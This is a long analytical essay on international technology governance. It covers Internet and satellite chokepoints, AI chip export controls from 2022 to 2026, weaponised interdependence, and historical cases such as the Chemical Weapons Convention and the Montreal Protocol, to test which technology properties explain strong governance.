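The Internet's designers gave it no central switchboard, so that if one route failed, messages could take another. In the 1990s many people, including President Bill Clinton, thought governments could hardly control it. *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) describes how the network became more centralised as it grew. It reports that about 300 undersea cables carry 97 per cent of Internet traffic between continents. In 2008 a ship's anchor broke two of them near the Egyptian coast, and many people from the Middle East to South Asia lost their connections.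 On land, a large share of traffic passes through exchange points in major cities, where companies connect their networks.

Governments regulate the Internet mainly through the firms that run it. They can order access providers to block a site, or tap a cable where it comes ashore. They can also use the domain name system, which translates a website's name into the numerical address of the machine that hosts it. Whoever controls a site's entry in that system can make the site hard to reach. Vermeer suggests that a different design might have made this sort of censorship harder.

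The United States kept control of the top level of this system for years. In the 1990s Jon Postel, an engineer who helped to run it, planned a global institution with the help of the ITU. According to Farrell and Newman, the American government threatened him with criminal sanctions. The government gave the job of managing the top level to the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a private non-profit incorporated in California. ICANN's contract with the Department of Commerce gave the government an implicit veto until the contract ended in 2016.

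Control through domain names and payments worked against online poker. In 2006 Congress banned unlawful gambling businesses from accepting payments from Americans over the Internet, but several foreign companies carried on. Prosecutors alleged that these companies deceived American banks by disguising gamblers' payments as purchases of things like jewellery and golf balls. On 15 April 2011 the government announced charges against the companies' founders, froze bank accounts and seized their .com names. It could seize the names because the firm that keeps the .com register is in Virginia. The two largest companies, PokerStars and Full Tilt, soon stopped offering Americans games for money.

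Turkey had less success against Twitter. In March 2014, after users had spread recordings that implicated officials in corruption, the government ordered access providers to block the site. The providers first changed Twitter's entry in their domain name servers, which translate site names into numerical addresses. Users switched to Google's servers, and people painted the addresses of those servers on walls. The authorities then blocked Twitter's own numerical addresses, and many people got round that with virtual private networks that routed their traffic through other countries. The Constitutional Court ruled against the ban two weeks after it began.

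The poker companies relied on banks to receive payments, whereas a Twitter user needed only one working route to the site. A government can close nearly every route at once, as Egypt did for about five days during the 2011 uprising, but this also cuts off the country's own businesses.

### From thirty-metre dishes to a terminal in a backpack

The ground stations for Intelsat's early satellites had dishes 25 to 30 metres across, too large to build in secret, and in most countries the state telephone company ran them. Forethought notes that this made some negotiation with the host government inevitable.

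The dishes had to be large because the satellites were far away and transmitted weak signals. A signal's strength falls with the square of the distance. Starlink's satellites orbit at about 550 kilometres instead of 36,000, which is 65 times closer, so other things being equal their signals arrive about 4,300 times stronger. Stronger signals and better electronics let the smallest Starlink terminal fit in a backpack. Starlink still needs ground stations to reach the rest of the Internet, but its satellites can relay traffic to one another by laser until it reaches a country that has allowed a ground station.

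Iran's long dispute over Starlink illustrates how dependence on physical infrastructure affects a host state's power. Iran has banned the service and says smugglers have brought in terminals. The ITU holds the countries that registered the network, Norway and the United States, responsible for dealing with unauthorised transmissions. Both told the ITU that SpaceX had not authorised the terminals and that the Iranian government might itself be the user (de Selding, in *US, Norway duck issue of illicit Starlink use in Iran*). An ITU board nevertheless asked them on 27 October 2023 to take immediate action to disable the terminals (de Selding, in *International regulators ask US, Norway to ‘immediately disable’ Starlink service in Iran*).

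The following March, the ITU board rejected their claim that Starlink could not locate its terminals in Iran, according to Space Intel Report. In a later decision, the board expressed "grave concern" at the complete lack of progress. It accepted that Starlink had no general duty to track other countries' terminals or to exclude a territory from its coverage, but said that cases where a government had reported unauthorised transmissions were different. It strongly urged both governments to have Starlink disable the terminals, and decided to report the problem to the 2027 world radio conference.

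The dispute over Starlink continued in October 2026, when Iran summoned the Norwegian ambassador and accused the United States and Israel of using the service to interfere in Iran (Xinhua, *Iran summons Norwegian envoy over Oslo's inaction on Starlink's "unauthorized" operations*, 2026). By December SpaceX was publicly denying that Iran used Starlink (SatNews, *SpaceX Denies Starlink Use by Iran as Dispute Escalates Over Terminals*, 2026).

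Starlink's small terminals have shifted control from the user's country towards the operator and the governments that license it. SpaceX can switch off service to a whole country. In December 2024, after Indian forces seized Starlink equipment from militants, Elon Musk said the satellites' beams were off over India, where the company was still waiting for a licence. Unlike Iran, India could offer SpaceX a huge market.

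Even the terminal may soon be unnecessary, because ordinary phones are beginning to connect directly to satellites. De Looper (2026) reports in *Regulators look to WRC-27 for direct-to-device rules* that these services still operate under an experimental ITU rule. Regulators from Spain, Britain and the United States want the 2027 World Radiocommunication Conference to agree on a permanent framework. If it does, host states will have clearer rights, but they will still depend on the operator to respect them.

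### How AI chips are made

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* identifies chokepoints where companies fabricate AI chips, where they distribute them and where customers get access to them. Another chokepoint comes earlier, in the supply of chipmaking machines. Manufacturers need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light to draw the finest patterns on silicon, and the Dutch company ASML is the only one that sells EUV machines. It sold 44 of them in 2024, at roughly $200 million or more each. The mirrors come from the German company Zeiss. An ASML subsidiary in San Diego supplies the light source, which gives the American government some legal hold over the machines.

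One company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes most of the best chips. The market researcher TrendForce put TSMC's share of the world's contract chipmaking revenue at about 70 per cent in mid-2025, and its share of the most advanced chips is higher. Nvidia, the American company that designs most AI chips, owns no chip factory and relies mainly on TSMC to make them. AI chips also need a special kind of fast memory, and nearly all of it comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States.

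Data centres are less concentrated. In 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's AI supercomputers and China about 15 per cent. But anyone with enough money, chips and electricity can build a data centre, and customers can use it from another continent. If a government controls only where chips go, a rival may still be able to rent access to them.

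### American controls from 2022 to 2026

The United States began broad controls on 7 October 2022, when the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted exports to China of advanced chips and the equipment for making them. Nvidia responded by designing chips for China that calculated just as fast but stayed under the limit by exchanging data more slowly. BIS closed this loophole in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). In *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), it extended American authority over equipment that foreign firms make with American technology.

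The Biden administration's last step was the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required licences to export chips to almost every country, with terms that varied by country group. It also covered the weights of some advanced models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

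The United States both loosened and tightened its controls for a while. In September 2025 it extended its restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on its blacklists, then suspended this extension from 10 November 2025 until 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025). The suspension was part of a truce in which China put off new controls on rare earths, metals that are used in many electronic products and refined mostly in China. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) let officials judge licence applications for certain chips to China case by case, instead of presuming refusal. But American guidance from June confirmed that companies headquartered in China need a licence for advanced chips even for delivery to another country (*BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5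 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026).

Chinese companies could still rent chips abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the latest rule as a way to stop them from using data centres in third countries to get round the restrictions. The rule took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips if the supplier knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China or in other countries under an American arms embargo, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The government thus regulates a service by attaching conditions to the hardware, and these still apply if somebody resells or repurposes the chips.

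"Significant" means a total score above 12 million. A chip's score is its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100, a leading chip of 2023, performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so it scores about 15,800. The limit is equivalent to about 760 H100s, less than 1 per cent of a cluster of 100,000. An operator can't avoid the limit by spreading the work over several linked sites. An operator that already serves such customers has 90 days to get a licence.

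The rule also added licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exemption for many American companies there. The government cited the risk of smuggling. The rule also formally abolished the AI Diffusion Rule's control on model weights. The government had never enforced that control, so nobody had tested it, and abolishing it doesn't necessarily mean the government thought software was too hard to control.

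### China's draft list

On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the controls would cover deploying restricted models overseas, but foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces. Technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers would be exempt. The government asked for comments by 15 November, and exporters must register certain transfers in the meantime.

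*China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that China would completely ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and agents that serve defence or core government work. Designs for chips that stack their parts in layers would need an export licence.

The American rule restricts remote use and the Chinese draft permits it, but they concern different kinds of use. A customer who rents American chips can train a model and keep the weights when the rental ends, whereas a customer who sends questions to a model in China gets only answers, and the provider can cut off access at any time. Keeping a model on its own machines therefore gives a company some of the control that physical infrastructure allows. The exemption for open-source technology reflects the fact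 that nobody can recall a published model, though China may also want its companies' cheap models to keep spreading abroad.

### Watching and cutting off

Farrell and Newman explain why a few states have so much power over global networks. They describe a network as nodes, such as banks or computers, joined by ties. Newcomers tend to connect to the nodes that already have the most ties, because those are the most useful, so a few hubs emerge. Businesses create these hubs to save money, and governments later use them for political ends.

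A government with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which a few guards could see every inmate. It can also cut others off from the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect. To do either, the government needs laws and agencies that let it give orders to the hub's owners, not just a hub on its territory.

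Farrell and Newman's main financial example is SWIFT, a cooperative near Brussels that carries payment instructions between banks. American and European banks founded it in 1973, partly because they feared depending on a rival system owned by a single New York bank. It connected about 500 firms in 22 countries in 1977 and some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries by 2016. The United States secretly obtained SWIFT's records after the attacks of September 2001 to trace terrorists' money, and a European law made SWIFT disconnect many Iranian banks in 2012. Farrell and Newman argue that the United States can use SWIFT both to monitor payments and to cut off banks as long as its allies agree. It can monitor the Internet without its allies because so many of the big companies are American, but it lacks the domestic institutions to demand that other states be cut off.

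Earlier scholars such as Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye held that dependence is usually mutual and that one-sided advantages shrink as networks gain more connections. Farrell and Newman call their two cases a test of plausibility, and two cases can't show how often their account holds. Farrell and Newman also exclude goods that have many suppliers and no shared network.

Chips fit the theory fairly well, although a supply chain is a looser network than SWIFT. The hubs are in several countries, so the United States has needed help from other governments. Under American pressure, the Dutch government has kept ASML from shipping any EUV machine to China, and in 2023 the Netherlands and Japan restricted exports of some older equipment. Data centres also make it possible to monitor use, because the operator knows who is paying for the computing power, even if it can't always tell who is behind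 the customer.

### Do chokepoints destroy themselves?

Using a chokepoint gives other countries a reason to do without it, as when Europe built the Ariane rocket. Farrell and Newman mention that Germany developed wireless technology because Britain dominated undersea cables before the First World War. Suppose importing chips saves a country $10 billion a year compared with making them, but a sudden cut-off would cost it $100 billion. Relying on imports makes sense only while the yearly chance of a cut-off is below 10 per cent. Once a supplier has cut off one customer, others may raise their estimates of that chance, and relaxing the controls won't necessarily lower those estimates.

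China's response supports this argument. In 2023 Huawei, a company under American sanctions, released a phone with an advanced processor that SMIC, a Chinese manufacturer, had made without EUV machines. The next year the Chinese government set up a chip investment fund of about $47 billion. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a Chinese team had built a prototype EUV machine that produced extreme ultraviolet light but had not yet made a working chip. China also guaranteed customers for its own manufacturers by discouraging Chinese companies from buying some of the weaker chips that the United States still allowed Nvidia to sell. The draft list restricts exports of AI chip designs, which suggests that China now thinks it has some worth protecting.

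But China wanted its own chip industry long before 2022. It set up its first national chip fund in 2014 and published ambitious targets the following year, so we can't credit the controls with all the later investment. China has also been slow to produce substitutes in quantity, because making advanced chips with older machines takes more steps and spoils more of the chips. An American official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, while Nvidia was selling millions. Chinese companies have also rented American chips in Malaysia, which suggests they couldn't buy equally good ones at home.

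AsiaOne reports that the controls have helped keep OpenAI and Anthropic ahead, but that Chinese rivals are finding workarounds. The controls seem to have deprived Chinese developers of several years' worth of good chips in the short term, and to have made it more likely that they will eventually stop needing American ones. Whether the United States benefits overall depends on how much the next few years matter compared with later ones, and on how it uses the time it has gained.

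### Does a chokepoint lead to an agreement?

States do not consent to the export controls that target them, but the power to cut off a rival could be useful in negotiations. *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) defines weaponised interdependence partly by the bargaining advantage it gives. The state at the centre of a network can offer to lift its controls in exchange for a promise.

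The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran provides evidence for both possibilities. Financial sanctions, including the loss of access to SWIFT, were among the pressures that brought Iran to the deal, and many of its banks were reconnected when it took effect. In 2018 the United States withdrew and threatened penalties against foreign firms that did business with Iran, even if they had no presence in America. The French finance minister complained that the United States was not the "economic policeman of the planet". The financial power that had helped to produce the deal also made it easier for the United States to leave, because it could reimpose much of the pressure without its allies' consent.

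How long a chokepoint is likely to last affects whether the state that controls it will trade it for an agreement. Suppose the chokepoint is worth 5 a year to that state, and an agreement would be worth 3 a year. If each year counts for 0.9 as much as the one before, a permanent chokepoint is worth 50 in total and the agreement 30, so the state will keep its chokepoint. If substitutes reduce the chokepoint's value by a fifth every year, its total is only about 18, and the agreement is the better choice. However, a rival that expects substitutes soon has less reason to make concessions. A deal is therefore easiest when the controlling state expects substitutes early and its rival expects them late, but governments that are confident in their own engineers will tend to expect the opposite.

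Two countries can reach a bargain more quickly when each controls a chokepoint the other depends on. In their 2025 truce, the United States and China each suspended a measure that hurt the other. However, they agreed only to pause their controls temporarily and set no rules for how anyone should use the technology.

The United States and China have agreed to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, and in September 2026 they set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents with advanced AI. These arrangements don't require either country to give up chips or models. China published its draft export controls in October, and the American rule on remote access took effect in November.

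## How well do these properties explain which technologies were governed?

Comparing several technologies on all five properties is a fairer test of how much the properties explain than choosing two examples, because anyone who chooses the examples can find a pair that fits. Uranium plants and encryption programs are one such pair. Uranium plants are large and few, and international inspectors visit most of them, while encryption programs are easy to copy, and the export controls on them largely collapsed.

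### Harris's ranking

In a 2016 volume for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, Elisa Harris ranks nuclear technology as the easiest to govern, biotechnology as harder and information technology as the hardest. Governments developed nuclear technology for weapons and still play the central part in it, while universities, companies and individuals have the largest stake in biology and computing. A nuclear bomb needs one of a few materials, which have limited civilian uses. Hiroshima made the danger of nuclear technology obvious from the start. Cyber attacks had not directly killed anyone by 2016.

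Harris also lists 27 kinds of governance measure and marks which ones each technology has. Information technology has 5, nuclear technology 22 (one only in part) and biotechnology 25, so a simple count would put biotechnology first. Biotechnology has national rules that nuclear technology lacks, such as reviews of risky research, but it has no international inspectors. The count supports Harris's ranking only if inspectors are given more weight than several national rules. That weighting is a judgement, though a reasonable one when the question is about international governance.

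The three technologies differ in almost every respect, so the ranking can't show which difference matters. It also leaves out economies of scale, and its measures for information technology cover only misuse. It omits radio frequencies and Internet standards, which makes communications look less governed than they are. Harris does discuss obstacles that have little to do with technology. For example, countries that export reactors have resisted tighter conditions of sale, and some developing countries regard controls as a way of denying them technology.

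### Vermeer's table

Vermeer asks whether each of four technologies poses security or safety risks, is dual use, has high barriers to entry for developers, and has physical assets that somebody can control. Nuclear technology has all four properties. Encryption products pose risks and are dual use, but have neither high barriers nor controllable assets. The Internet is dual use and has controllable assets, but its barriers have fallen over time, and Vermeer scores it as posing no security risks. Genetic engineering poses risks and has controllable assets, but it has no high barriers, and Vermeer scores it as not dual use.

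Vermeer does not classify genetic engineering as dual use, although it could help to make weapons. Vermeer explains that this answer describes policies at the time of the Asilomar conference in 1975, and treats biological weapons as a separate subject. Harris, who asks about weapons, treats biology as dual use. Vermeer's score for the Internet similarly reflects how few dangers its designers foresaw, and today's Internet would probably count as dual use.

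Vermeer says the list of properties is not exhaustive, and it leaves out economies of scale and the number of users. Vermeer chose the four technologies because influential people had already proposed them as models for governing AI and because they differ from each other, so they are not a random sample. The table has only one row for genetic engineering, so it can't explain why biologists kept to the 1974 pause while He Jiankui ignored the 2015 statement. Vermeer attributes this mainly to how much researchers agreed. In the 1970s a small community had to settle a narrow safety question, whereas editing embryos raised ethical questions and affected many more people.

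### Eight technologies compared

A wider comparison needs a measure of how strong governance is. *Technology and International Institutions* (Rabitz, 2023) measures the scope of an international response (how much of the problem it covers) and its depth (how precise and binding it is, and how much support or enforcement backs it). The scores in the table below are judgements. "Strong" means binding rules backed by inspections, trade penalties or shared control, "moderate" means binding rules with little such backing, and "weak" means rules that are voluntary or easy to avoid. Each technology has a date because its properties change.

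| Technology | Military use | Economies of scale | Barriers to entry | End users | Physical infrastructure | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear technology, 1968 | High | High | High | Few | High | Restraint agreement and supply control: strong |
| Communications satellites, 1964 | Medium | High | High | Few | High | Joint operation: strong |
| Toxic chemicals, 1993 | Medium | High | Medium | Many | Medium | Restraint agreement and supply control: strong |
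| Ozone-depleting chemicals, 1987 | Low | High | Medium | Many | High | Restraint agreement: strong |
| Biotechnology, 2001 | Medium | Medium | Medium | Many | Low | Restraint agreement and supply control: moderate |
| Radio, 1947 | High | Medium | Low | Many | Medium | Coordination agreement: moderate |
| Encryption software, 1996 | High | High | Low | Many | Low | Supply control: weak |
| Cyber weapons, 2015 | High | Medium | Low | Many | Low | Voluntary norms: weak |

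Barriers to entry and physical infrastructure together separate the four strongly governed technologies from the others. None of the four scores low on either property, and each of the others scores low on at least one. Military use explains little, since the strongly governed technologies range from low to high on it. Economies of scale explain more, but encryption has them too and was not strongly governed. Its economies of scale come from cheap copying, which doesn't concentrate production in places that governments can find.

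This pattern is fragile. Toxic chemicals get "medium" for infrastructure because an army needs tonnes of them, along with storage tanks and machines for filling shells. But a terrorist needs far less, and a small laboratory can make enough to kill. If infrastructure were scored "low" for this reason, the pattern would no longer hold.

The "many" end users of ozone-depleting chemicals include everyone with a refrigerator or an aerosol can, most of whom didn't know or care which gas was inside. If we instead counted the manufacturers who bought the gas, the answer would be "few", and the number of users would look much more important in explaining which technologies were governed.

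Putting all kinds of governance on one scale is also unfair to radio, because an agreement on frequencies can work well without much enforcement.

### Inspectors in the chemical industry

These properties explain the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 least well. The materials, equipment and know-how for chemical weapons are easier to get than those for nuclear or biological weapons, according to The New Atlantis' *The Future of Chemical Weapons*. Thousands of private plants handle relevant chemicals and have trade secrets to protect. The Office of Technology Assessment's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993) notes that earlier arms control had seldom affected private industry much. This convention requires companies to declare what they produce and to give international inspectors access, according to the U.S. Senate's *Senate Executive Report 104-33*.

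The inspectors work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Ninety states declared relevant activities for 2024, and another 11 reported that they had none, according to the OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026). By comparison, about 15 countries have plants that enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel.

The convention makes this manageable by sorting chemicals into three lists, or schedules. *The role of industry in the Chemical Weapons Convention*, by the global industry association ICCA, describes them. Schedule 1 covers chemicals with very few commercial uses, such as nerve agents, and has the strictest rules. Schedule 2 covers chemicals with some commercial uses, such as thiodiglycol, which is used in inks but can easily be turned into mustard gas. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry uses in large volumes,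 such as phosgene, a First World War chemical weapon that manufacturers now use to make plastics. Inspectors can also visit some plants that make unlisted organic chemicals.

American chemical companies had not always wanted such a treaty. In the 1960s they lobbied against the 1925 ban on using chemical weapons and for more spending on chemical warfare. The industry's reputation then suffered from lawsuits over Agent Orange, a defoliant that American forces had sprayed in Vietnam, and from the 1984 gas leak in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people. The industry badly needed to repair its reputation, and by 1990 two companies were refusing to sell the US Army an ingredient for nerve gas.

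Companies joined the negotiations on the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1986, according to *Genesis and Historical Development* by NACWC, the Indian authority that implements the convention. In 1989, industry representatives met governments in Canberra and fully supported a chemical weapons ban, according to the Indian defence institute IDSA (2012). American companies helped write the rules on inspections and confidential information, and tested them in seven full trial inspections (FAS, *Industry, business support CWC*).

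The most important protection is managed access. A state that accuses another of cheating can request a challenge inspection at short notice. Under managed access, the plant's staff may cover sensitive equipment, switch off computers and put away papers unrelated to chemical weapons. They can also insist that inspectors test samples only for the listed chemicals, so that the tests show whether nerve gas is present but not how the company makes its products. If the staff withhold something, they must make every reasonable effort to show in another way that they are not hiding a violation. In the earlier algebra, managed access lowers g, the damage that openness does, by more than it lowers the chance of detection.

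The chemical industry's concentration also helped. FAS's *Industry strongly supports CWC, says treaty reasonable and effective*, which argued for ratification, reports that one trade association represented 193 companies with more than 90 per cent of American capacity for basic chemicals. Negotiators could so settle most objections with one organisation. FAS's *Business backs the CWC* reports that the companies also wanted to protect about $60 billion of yearly exports. The convention bans trade in Schedule 2 chemicals with countries outside it, and the industry estimated that staying out would cost up to $600 million a year in sales. That was only 1 per cent of exports, but more than most companies expected to spend on complying.

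At a 1997 Senate Foreign Relations Committee hearing on the Chemical Weapons Convention, the chairman, who opposed the convention, warned that foreign competitors could use inspections for industrial espionage. The Senate approved the convention by 74 votes to 26, but the US law implementing it lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds.

Drug companies' support for inspections depended on the details. Their American trade association supported the chemical convention. But BWPP's *Civil society preparations for the 7th BWC Review Conference 2011* recounts that in July 1998 the association objected to on-site inspections for biological weapons because they might reveal proprietary information and damage companies' reputations. Russian inspectors had badly handled a visit to a Pfizer plant in 1994, which made the companies warier. Chemical inspectors also looked mostly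 for listed substances, whereas biological inspectors could have examined the processes drug companies depend on.

Chemical inspections are weaker than they sound. Before the pandemic the OPCW carried out about 240 industrial inspections a year at roughly 5,000 eligible sites, so an average site had about a 5 per cent chance of a visit in a given year. That is below the one-in-nine chance of detection needed in the first example of the repeated game, although inspectors visited the most sensitive sites more often. ICCA regards routine visits as a way to build confidence and thinks states should use challenge inspections to investigate suspected violations, but no state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

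The Chemical Weapons Convention has still achieved a lot. A *New Atlantis* article from the 2000s put the number of countries with chemical weapons at about six, down from nearly twenty in the 1980s. But *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) reports that Syria used chemical weapons again after joining in 2013, which led members to suspend some of its rights.

The chemical industry is open to international inspectors, although the technology's properties alone would probably have kept them out. Vaynman and Volpe avoid this difficulty by classifying chemicals as a niche technology in their dataset. A more natural reading is that a willing industry and careful inspection rules can make up for fairly unfavourable properties.

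### What made the Montreal Protocol work?

In 1974 two chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators, aerosols and foam, could destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. Two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs within about a decade. Later amendments phased them out almost completely, and every UN member state eventually joined the protocol.

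Explanations of the case usually credit the small number of producers, the availability of substitutes, and members' restrictions on trade with outsiders. The timing helps separate the effects of these three features.

The American company DuPont made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, and a few dozen other firms made most of the rest. Having so few producers made an agreement easier to negotiate and police, but it can't explain why governments acted in 1987, since the industry had been just as concentrated in the 1970s.

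In 1987, many uses of CFCs had no good substitute. DuPont had stopped most of its research on substitutes around 1980, because CFCs were cheaper and no ban was imminent. In 1986 it said substitutes could be ready in about five years if regulation created a market. The expectation of substitutes was therefore enough for the first cuts, and the treaty helped create the substitutes. The full phase-out followed once companies were confident they would have substitutes to sell.

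The Montreal Protocol's trade rules mostly explain why other countries joined. Suppose a country gains 3 by staying outside and continuing to make CFCs, but would lose 10 if it couldn't trade them with anyone. Members can't trade CFCs with outsiders, so if members make up a share m of the market, the country loses 10m and joins when m is above 0.3. The protocol could not take effect until countries with two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it. By then the country in this example would lose about 6.7 by staying outside, and each new member raised the loss for those still outside.

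A country with a large home market might lose only 4 if all its trade stopped. It would then lose about 2.7 from the trade restrictions and prefer to stay out. China and India stayed out at first. They joined in 1991 and 1992, after rich countries agreed in 1990 to set up a fund to pay for developing countries to switch. This suggests that the trade measures were not enough to bring in the two largest holdouts.

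The large net benefit of cutting CFCs may have mattered more than any of these features. A 1988 US government study estimated that controls would cost the United States about $21 billion, and that cutting CFCs would bring it more than $1 trillion in benefits even if no other country acted, mainly because fewer people would die of skin cancer. With those payoffs, the United States hardly faced a Prisoner's Dilemma, whereas few governments would expect to benefit from giving up missiles if others kept theirs.

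Compliance was also fairly easy to check without intrusive inspections, because CFCs escape into the air, where they can be measured. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas had been rising for several years, and other scientists then traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the authorities acted.

### Too few cases

Even if each of the five properties could only be high or low, there would be 32 possible combinations, and eight technologies can cover at most eight of them. In practice, the properties also tend to occur together. Nuclear technology has high barriers, heavy infrastructure, few users and economies of scale, so we can't tell from its history which of these made it governable. Barriers and infrastructure have the strongest association with strong governance in the table, but their effects are hard to separate because the two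 are also correlated.

Some properties will match the record by luck. Four of the eight technologies have strong governance. A property that divided the eight at random into two groups of four would have a one in 70 chance of matching that pattern perfectly. But if scholars tried twenty unrelated properties, the chance that at least one matched would be about 25 per cent. Scholars don't publish a list of the properties they considered and dropped, so readers can't easily allow for this.

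Hindsight also makes the properties seem to match the outcomes more closely. Someone who knows that encryption controls failed is likely to score encryption as hard to control, although Diffie and Landau think the controls worked for decades. Someone scoring nuclear technology in 1963 might well have shared Kennedy's fear of 15 to 25 nuclear powers and rated it hard to control too. If Kemp is right that most states didn't want the bomb, low demand explains part of nuclear technology's good record.

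Scholars also tend to study the same famous treaties. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* finds that work on military AI draws on the INF Treaty, the START treaties and the chemical and biological weapons conventions. Technologies that states never tried to govern get much less attention, although a fair comparison would need to include them. Vermeer quotes the researcher Matthijs Maas's warning that half the lessons from history are wrong "but we don't know which half".

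Great-power relations and a crisis explain the timing of the Chemical Weapons Convention much better than the technology does. In 1984 the United States proposed a treaty with mandatory challenge inspections. NACWC credits Iraq's chemical attacks on Iranian forces with giving the talks new impetus. The Soviet Union accepted the principle of such inspections in 1987, and negotiators finished the text in 1992, after the Cold War had ended. A ban on nerve gas was no easier to verify then than it had been in 1984.

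Good relations between countries don't explain everything. Russia and the United States were also on fairly good terms in the 1990s, when talks on inspections for biological weapons were under way, but the talks failed. A plausible reason is that biology is harder to inspect, although the change of American administration in 2001 may have been another.

Domestic interests are hard to treat as a rival explanation, because technology helps create them. Drug companies, for example, opposed biological inspections partly because of how they make drugs. A statistical study that controlled for industry's attitude would therefore hide some of the technology's effect. But domestic interests also have other causes. The chemical industry's desire to repair its reputation had little to do with chemistry.

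### Rabitz on timing

Rabitz thinks the age of a technology matters more than one would expect from most lists of properties. Early on, uncertainty and unequal capacities among states hinder strong rules, and later, lock-in hinders change. The uncertainty is about whether the technology can be made to work, whether anyone will buy it, and what effects it will have. States with most of the capacity want to keep the benefits, while other states mostly see the risks or want a share of the benefits.

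A technology becomes locked in as companies, armed forces, universities and regulators organize themselves around it. States then tend to turn the weak early rules into law with little change.

David Collingridge argued in 1980 that people can easily change a technology when it is new but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, changing it has become expensive and slow. Rabitz extends this idea, known as the dilemma of control, by adding that governments have to agree with each other as well as understand the problem.

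A simple calculation illustrates the dilemma. Suppose that after t years people understand a fraction t/20 of a technology's effects and can still change a fraction 1 − t/20 of the technology. If a rule's value is the product of these two fractions, it peaks in year 10 at only a quarter of the possible benefit. If lock-in were half as fast, the value would peak in year 20 at half the possible benefit. If learning were twice as fast instead, the value would also peak at half, but in year 10.

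Rabitz uses nuclear power as an example of rules that came late. Reactors spread from a handful of countries in the 1950s to 32 by 2024, and people learned much more about accidents, waste and costs. Safety rules became more binding over the same period. But the first two new agreements after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986 covered warning other countries of an accident and helping them afterwards, not preventing one. The Convention on Nuclear Safety of 1994 turned existing non-binding standards into law, with weak provisions for reporting and review. Rabitz argues that without lock-in, states would have created stronger international oversight.

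Synthetic biology, the design or redesign of living things, is Rabitz's example of a technology that is still too new. Most of the research happens in China and a few industrial countries. Experts disagree on how to distinguish it from older genetic engineering. The World Health Organization has issued non-binding guidance on modified mosquitoes, and parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity have adopted decisions that mostly repeat what they had already agreed. Poorer countries want access to the technology or protection from its risks, while the United States has opposed rules that might burden its industry or weaken its patents.

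The theory explains well why rules often harden without becoming much more demanding. But Rabitz offers the cases as illustrations, and weak rules have other possible causes. Governments may have kept nuclear safety rules weak after Chernobyl because they didn't want foreigners supervising their power stations, and they might also have objected to foreign supervision of a new technology.

Nuclear weapons also fit the theory less well than nuclear safety does. The Non-Proliferation Treaty imposed binding inspections in 1968, when nuclear power was young and states' capacity was very unequal. The Montreal Protocol conflicts with both halves of the theory. Governments agreed to large cuts before scientists had established what was causing the Antarctic ozone hole, and then phased out chemicals that industry had used for more than fifty years. Lock-in may have been weaker than it looked, since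 refrigerators could keep food cold with a different gas. Rabitz accepts that the strength of these effects varies between technologies, which leaves open which properties matter.

### Do few suppliers help or hurt?

Rabitz claims that concentration makes agreement harder, which seems to contradict the evidence that a few suppliers can control a technology more easily than many can. Rabitz acknowledges that some scholars have long thought a small, powerful group can create rules for everyone, but doubts that this usually applies to technology.

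The two views are mostly about different kinds of governance. Supply control needs only the suppliers to agree, so it is easier when there are few of them. Under a restraint agreement, those same suppliers have to give something up, and they will resist if most of the benefits go to other people. The 2026 votes on autonomous weapons followed that pattern fairly closely. In a joint operation, the leader may accept partners on favourable terms, as the United States did with Intelsat.

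How evenly the capacity is spread among the states that have to agree also matters. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union had nearly all the world's long-range missiles. The Soviet Union had more missiles, but the United States had more warheads and bombers, so neither was far enough ahead overall to refuse a freeze. In 1946 only the United States had the bomb, and the Baruch Plan failed. Concentration can therefore help when two similar states hold the capacity, but if only one does, it may prevent any agreement except on that state's terms.

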